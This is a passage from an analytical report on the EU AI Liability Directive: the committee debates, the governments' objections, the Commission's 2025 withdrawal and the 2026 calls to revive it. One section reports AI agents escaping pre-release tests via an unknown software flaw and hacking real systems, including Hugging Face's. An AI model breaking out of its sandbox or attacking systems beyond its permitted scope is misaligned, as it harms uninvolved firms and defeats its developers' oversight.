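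Hacker's options included presuming that each company bears an equal share (EUR 30,000 here), exempting small and medium-sized companies from liability, and banning contract terms that prevent companies further down the chain from recovering their share. He also recommended model contract terms for dividing liability. Equal shares are simple, but they could be hard on a small software firm that made a minor mistake with a large company's model. Exempting small companies would move the cost elsewhere, possibly to the victim if nobody else could pay. The ban on contract terms seems the most promising of the three, because it protects smaller companies without taking anything from the victim.

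### The debates of December 2024 and January 2025

JURI discussed the proposal on 5 December 2024. Its members disagreed about whether the EU needed to harmonise non-contractual liability for AI. A Commission representative wanted the work to move quickly, and Voss said there were still gaps to address.

Voss could not count on the support of his own political group. Vixio's *MEPs Challenge Commission On AI Overregulation* (2024) reported that two other members of the European People's Party, Andreas Schwab and Arba Kokalari, had sent the Commission a written question. They were concerned about competitiveness, particularly a disproportionate burden on small companies and startups.

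IMCO held its own debate on 28 January 2025, which Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* described as lively. Złotowski said that he would recommend rejection and that Parliament should first see the full impact of the Product Liability Directive. Jorge Martín Frías, a Spanish member of the Patriots for Europe group, blamed Europe's lag in innovation on its habit of regulating. The German liberal Svenja Hahn called the directive "profoundly unnecessary and even problematic" and said nobody knew of a case that existing law did not cover. The Social Democrats and the radical left supported the proposal.

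Hahn's argument is stronger than it may look, because even the Commission knew of no relevant court case in 2022. But a lack of court cases does not show that the existing rules work, since a victim who cannot get the evidence may never sue. National fault rules already covered the rejected job applicant, whose difficulty was proving the claim.

The complaint about overlap was right for injuries from defective products, where the new Product Liability Directive already makes proof easier, but wrong for discrimination and most purely financial losses. Złotowski's suggestion to wait was reasonable for those injuries, but the wait would have been long, since that directive would not apply until December 2026. Parliament would also have learned little from waiting about the kinds of damage that the directive excludes.

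Voss told IMCO that harmonised rules would not add to companies' administrative burden, and suggested that the EU might merge the 27 national sets of liability rules into one. He was also willing to consider dropping the proposal if it added no value for businesses, consumers or member states. Two days later, on 30 January, JURI held a hearing on the proposal and a presentation of the EPRS study.

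### Voss's consultation and timetable

Voss wanted to make the file an example of inclusive, evidence-based and transparent lawmaking, according to *Timeline of EU's AI Liability Directive takes shape* (Bertuzzi, 2025). He opened a public consultation on 3 February 2025 and gave respondents until 17 March to reply. The questionnaire asked whether AI posed unique legal challenges that existing rules did not cover, whether liability rules harmed innovation, and whether the directive should become a regulation.

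The last question was not neutral. It included the claim that under the Commission's proposal companies would face "27 very different liability regimes", with high legal uncertainty and litigation costs that would hurt small companies and widen the gap with large technology companies from outside the EU. Respondents who had just read this would be more likely to favour a regulation, which weakened their answers as evidence.

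Stieffatre reported the rest of the plan in *Timetable for AI liability directive coming into focus*, citing a LinkedIn post by Voss's assistant, Kai Zenner. After a second consultation, Voss would publish his draft report on 4 June 2025. Members would have until July to propose amendments, and a final consultation would follow in October. JURI was due to vote in January 2026 and the plenary in February. Parliament would then have had its own position, nearly three and a half years after the Commission's proposal, but it would still have needed the agreement of the Council, where a group of governments led by France opposed the directive.

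## Withdrawal, the decision not to sue and calls for revival, February 2025 to December 2026

On 11 February 2025, eight days after Voss opened his consultation, the Commission published its 2025 work programme and listed the AI Liability Directive among the proposals it planned to withdraw. It saw "no foreseeable agreement" on the text and said it would assess whether to make another proposal or choose a different approach.

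The decision was not yet final, and Parliament and the Council had six months to object. Maroš Šefčovič, the commissioner who presented the programme, said some of the listed proposals had been stuck for years. He called the list an invitation to debate and said the two institutions could still save a proposal by committing to extensive work on it, Kroet reports in *Don't drop AI liability mechanism, lead lawmaker warns Commission*.

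### What governments had objected to

Governments disagreed about the European Commission's proposal, as shown by comments from 14 of them that the Council circulated in October 2024. France asked not to resume negotiations. It recalled that at a meeting in May 2024, most member states had expressed serious reservations about continuing. French courts could already order companies to hand over evidence, even before a lawsuit, and could sometimes presume causation, so France saw no clearly identified problem for the directive to solve. Finland and Sweden also considered their existing rules adequate. Czechia said it was hard to judge the proposal without any experience of AI liability cases, and feared that new fault-based rules would overshadow the kinds of strict liability already in Czech law.

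Other governments supported the aim but objected to the text. Belgium found the system too complicated for the benefit to victims, and Austria expected it to help them very little. The Netherlands feared that defendants would prolong cases by arguing over whether the presumption applied. It gave the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that bumps into a baby chair. The software may have failed to recognise the chair, or it may have recognised the chair but the steering failed. The victim would have to prove that the AI was at fault for the collision before the court could apply the presumption. The example is a good argument against Hacker's expectation that claimants would have little trouble proving that the output caused the damage.

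Disclosure before a lawsuit was another obstacle. Finland strongly opposed it, Belgium had no such procedure, and Lithuania thought it interfered too much with national procedural law.

Some of the demands were also incompatible. Denmark wanted the directive to cover only high-risk systems, while Belgium asked why victims of other systems should have less protection. Latvia wanted governments to consider strict liability, particularly for banned systems. Italy would accept the presumption of causality only if it did not become strict liability in practice. Croatia was content with the presumption as drafted.

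Hungary, which held the Council's rotating presidency, tried to save Article 4 by proposing a version with most of it removed. The Council of the EU's *Presidency Discussion Paper on the AI Liability Directive Proposal* (2024) suggested one set of conditions for all AI systems, without the closed list of AI Act breaches or the exception for accessible evidence. Claimants would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage, so the change would not have solved the Dutch problem. Several governments questioned the directive's added value at a meeting on 11 November, according to MLex's *EU countries voice opposition to draft European AI Liability Directive*.

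Agreement may still have been possible. The October document contains no comments from the other 13 governments, including those of Germany and Spain, and several of the critics offered to help simplify the text. According to the European Parliament, Poland, which took over the presidency in January 2025, was interested in continuing. Neither Parliament nor the Council had adopted a position, so the deadlock between them that the Commission described was a prediction.

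### Simplification and the Paris summit

The withdrawal also suited the Commission's campaign to simplify EU law and reduce the burden on companies, as Kroet pointed out in *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, argued that member states would have applied the directive in different ways. Her criticism was fair, because the directive set only minimum rules, but withdrawing it left the national differences in place.

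The Commission also withdrew a proposed regulation on standard-essential patents, which cover technology needed to comply with a technical standard. It gave the same reason, although Parliament had adopted its position on that proposal in February 2024. This suggests that the withdrawals depended on the Commission's priorities as well as each proposal's progress.

The evidence that American pressure led to the withdrawal is mostly its timing. The Commission announced it just after US Vice President JD Vance criticised the EU's approach to AI regulation at a summit in Paris, where he also met Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. Tiemo Wölken, a German Social Democrat in Parliament, asked the Commission for documents about the decision and, when he received no answer, sued for access at the EU's General Court. The documents might show whether the meeting in Paris influenced the decision,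 but winning the case would not revive the directive.

Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) concludes that American opposition may have influenced the Commission, but that the directive's prospects were already poor. This seems right, since the governments had objected months before the summit. The Commission must also have prepared most of its work programme by the time of the summit, although it could have added the directive's withdrawal late.

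### The argument in Parliament

Voss called the planned withdrawal a "strategic mistake". He said it would leave AI liability to 27 national legal systems, which would benefit large technology companies and suffocate European startups. JURI members questioned Virkkunen about it at length in April, and Agence Europe headlined its report *Henna Virkkunen evasive in response to criticism*.

Voss then wrote to von der Leyen, Virkkunen and Michael McGrath, the justice commissioner, together with Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat who had been one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act. They suggested including an updated directive in the digital simplification package planned for the end of 2025, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI liability directive*. The approach was clever because a single set of liability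 rules could count as simplification.

Kai Zenner, Voss's adviser in the European Parliament, set out the case in more detail for the law firm Simmons & Simmons in June 2025. He argued that liability rules apply only after harm has occurred, so companies would not have to redesign their products. He said they would probably need insurance, but cited a Commission figure that 85% of products and services sold in the EU's internal market are already insured. He also wanted rules for sharing liability between companies, so that small firms would not have to pay for the mistakes of large developers.

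Much of this describes a law that the Commission never proposed. Verfassungsblog concluded that the withdrawal hurt victims more than businesses, because the 2022 text left so much to national law. Voss's complaint about 27 legal systems was a better argument for the regulation the EPRS study had recommended than for the 2022 proposal.

IMCO took the opposite view in the opinion it adopted on 20 May 2025 by 32 votes to 15, as Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”* reported. It called the directive premature and unnecessary, and asked JURI to propose rejecting it. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament's Committee on Internal Market and Consumer Protection adopted opinion*, IMCO argued that the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive had already increased the obligations of developers and users, and that the Commission had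 relied on hypothetical scenarios instead of market data. IMCO feared that legislating before anyone had evaluated those laws would deter innovation, burden national legal systems and encourage predatory lawsuits.

IMCO's best point was its criticism of the evidence, since the Commission had based much of its case on a hypothetical cleaning robot. IMCO's claim that the directive was redundant was weaker, as the job applicant's case shows. The fear of predatory lawsuits also seems exaggerated, because claimants would usually have had to prove fault, although even a weak request for documents can be expensive for a small company.

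The opinion did not bind JURI, but the margin suggests that Voss would have struggled to win a majority in plenary. Parliament's history of the file lists no draft report by him, so the one he had planned for June apparently never appeared.

### The July 2025 study on strict liability

On 24 July 2025, Parliament published another study for JURI, *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*. According to Inside Privacy, the study concluded that neither the Product Liability Directive nor the Commission's proposal dealt adequately with high-risk AI. The proposal would have made fault-based claims easier to prove but kept the fault requirement. The study recommended strict liability instead, possibly in a regulation.

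Under this regime, a victim would only have to show that a high-risk system had caused the harm. The provider, the deployer or both would have to pay, depending on how far each was involved. As in Parliament's 2020 draft, force majeure would be a defence but having taken care would not. Reckless behaviour by the victim might also be a defence. The law would not cap compensation or limit the kinds of damage covered, which would include damage to the AI system itself.

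If a hospital's high-risk system injured ten patients, the hospital could compensate them and then bring one product liability claim against the manufacturer. The study argued that this would cost less than ten separate investigations, because professional providers and deployers can investigate recurring faults and renegotiate their contracts. It also argued that detailed disclosure rules would be unnecessary because victims would no longer have to prove fault, though the parties would have a limited duty to exchange information.

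The plan is simpler for victims than the 2022 proposal, but the law would have to specify which rejections by a recruitment system count as harm. Hacker had avoided this problem by reserving strict liability for systems that should not harm anyone.

It would also expose companies to more liability than Parliament had wanted in 2020, because it had no caps on compensation and used the AI Act's broader definition of high-risk systems. Governments that had resisted a rebuttable presumption were unlikely to accept this.

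### The formal withdrawal and the decision not to sue

The Commission said it had considered the views of Parliament and the member states, and confirmed the withdrawal. The EU's Official Journal published it on 6 October 2025.

Parliament could still ask the Court of Justice to annul the decision. The leading case is *Council v Commission* (C-409/13), a 2015 judgment about a proposal on financial aid to non-EU countries. The Court held that the Commission may withdraw a proposal before the Council has acted on it, but this power is not a veto over legislation. The Commission must give Parliament and the Council its reasons and, if they challenge the withdrawal, support those reasons with convincing evidence or arguments.

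In that case, the Commission had withdrawn its proposal because Parliament and the Council were about to change it so much that it could no longer achieve its purpose. Nobody had yet amended the AI Liability Directive, so Parliament could have argued that an expected deadlock was a weaker reason for withdrawal, particularly since its own committee had barely started work. The Commission could have pointed to the governments' comments and IMCO's vote. Verfassungsblog expected the Court to uphold a withdrawal unless the Commission failed to justify it adequately.

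On 3 December 2025, JURI voted 20 to 2, with 1 abstention, to recommend that Parliament not sue, according to the European Parliament's *Minutes* (2025). The committee met behind closed doors, and the minutes do not record how individual members voted, so Voss's vote is not public.

Bertuzzi (2025), in *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers*, reported that opposition from the centre-right was decisive, and that progressive members gave up the challenge to avoid harming their case in another lawsuit. That lawsuit was apparently the one over the patents proposal, where Parliament had a better case because it had adopted a position before the Commission withdrew the text. A defeat over AI liability could have set a precedent that weakened that case. Bertuzzi concluded that JURI's vote had probably ended the directive for good.

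### Harm from an AI agent before its release

During testing in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents used a previously unknown flaw in a software tool to reach the internet, and OpenAI later acknowledged that early warning signs could have prompted a faster response, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic and Meta then said that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests.

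The debate over the directive had largely concerned products that companies were already selling or using. But an AI agent could also escape from a developer's tests and break into a small European software firm that has no contract with the developer. The firm would then have to close for a week, pay for an investigation and win back its customers.

The 2022 proposal would have allowed the firm to sue, since it covered companies and did not require the AI system to be on the market. But the firm could have obtained a disclosure order only if the system was high-risk, and a general-purpose agent in testing probably would not have been. France had pointed out a similar gap in 2024, noting that the proposal did not cover providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk.

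Without the developer's records, the firm would have had to prove fault, for instance that the developer had ignored warnings. If the firm succeeded, the court could have presumed that this fault led to the agent's output, provided the link was excessively difficult to prove. The developer might have argued that poor security let the agent out but did not influence what it did next. A court could have rejected that argument by treating the break-in itself as the output.

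Even so, the directive would have come too late for the victims of 2026, who would have had to rely on existing law whether or not the Commission withdrew the proposal. On Voss's timetable, the plenary would have voted in February 2026, and the directive would have applied only to damage that occurred after the two-year deadline for member states to write it into national law.

Existing law does little to help the firm prove its case. The new Product Liability Directive covers individuals, not companies, and the developer had not yet put the agent on the market. The Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over such incidents, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), but any fines under the AI Act would not go to the firm.

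The firm can bring a fault claim under national law. In some circumstances, French, Dutch and Swedish courts can order disclosure of the developer's records before the firm sues, but Belgian courts cannot. A frank public report like OpenAI's would help the firm show fault. If the developer were less open, the firm would face the problem of proof that the Commission described in 2022. The July 2025 study's strict liability regime would help only if the agent counted as high-risk.

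### The October 2026 debate

These incidents brought liability back onto Parliament's agenda. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Virkkunen maintained that the AI Act was enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents. Benifei answered that fines punish companies without compensating victims, who still struggle to prove fault and causation. Members also called for the directive's revival in written question E-10-2026-003743. The Commission does not appear to have published a reply by early December.

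Parliament discussed the subject on 22 October 2026, during a plenary debate on global AI governance. Jozef Síkela, the commissioner for international partnerships, said the Commission had supported the directive but had met "big reluctance" in the Council, according to *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026). He added that Parliament and the Council had not agreed and that nobody expected them to do so soon. His account matches the governments' comments, although Parliament and the Council had never begun negotiating. Síkela also said that the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive cover certain aspects of liability, a more modest claim than Virkkunen's.

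Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Social Democrat, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for the directive to be revived. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability law that also covered the testing and development of AI. She said nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative, and people hold its manufacturer liable. Her comparison supports strict liability rather than the 2022 proposal. If it covered financial losses, van Sparrentak's broader law would help the software firm more than reviving that proposal would.

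OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested something similar after the Hugging Face break-in. Stanciuc reports that Altman's framework would make companies liable if their models could carry out cyberattacks on their own.

Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the European People's Party, accused the Greens and Socialists of living on a different planet. She argued that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook and that European developers were falling behind American and Chinese competitors. Competitiveness is a reason to keep liability rules simple and predictable, but the AI Act does not meet the demand for compensation.

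Voss, from the same political group, called for an international inspection system modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would include mandatory testing before AI systems enter the market, notification of incidents and liability requirements.

Renew Europe, Parliament's liberal group, held a seminar on AI chatbots and children on 10 November. Megan Garcia spoke about her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide in 2024. She believes his conversations with a chatbot contributed to his death. The Irish member Michael McNamara said parents may see what a chatbot told their child, but will find it much harder to learn how the company designed it to respond to a child in distress. Renew Europe's *When AI chatbots harm children, who is responsible?* (2026) noted that the Commission had promised to assess whether a new liability proposal was warranted, and said the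 assessment should consider how easily families can seek redress.
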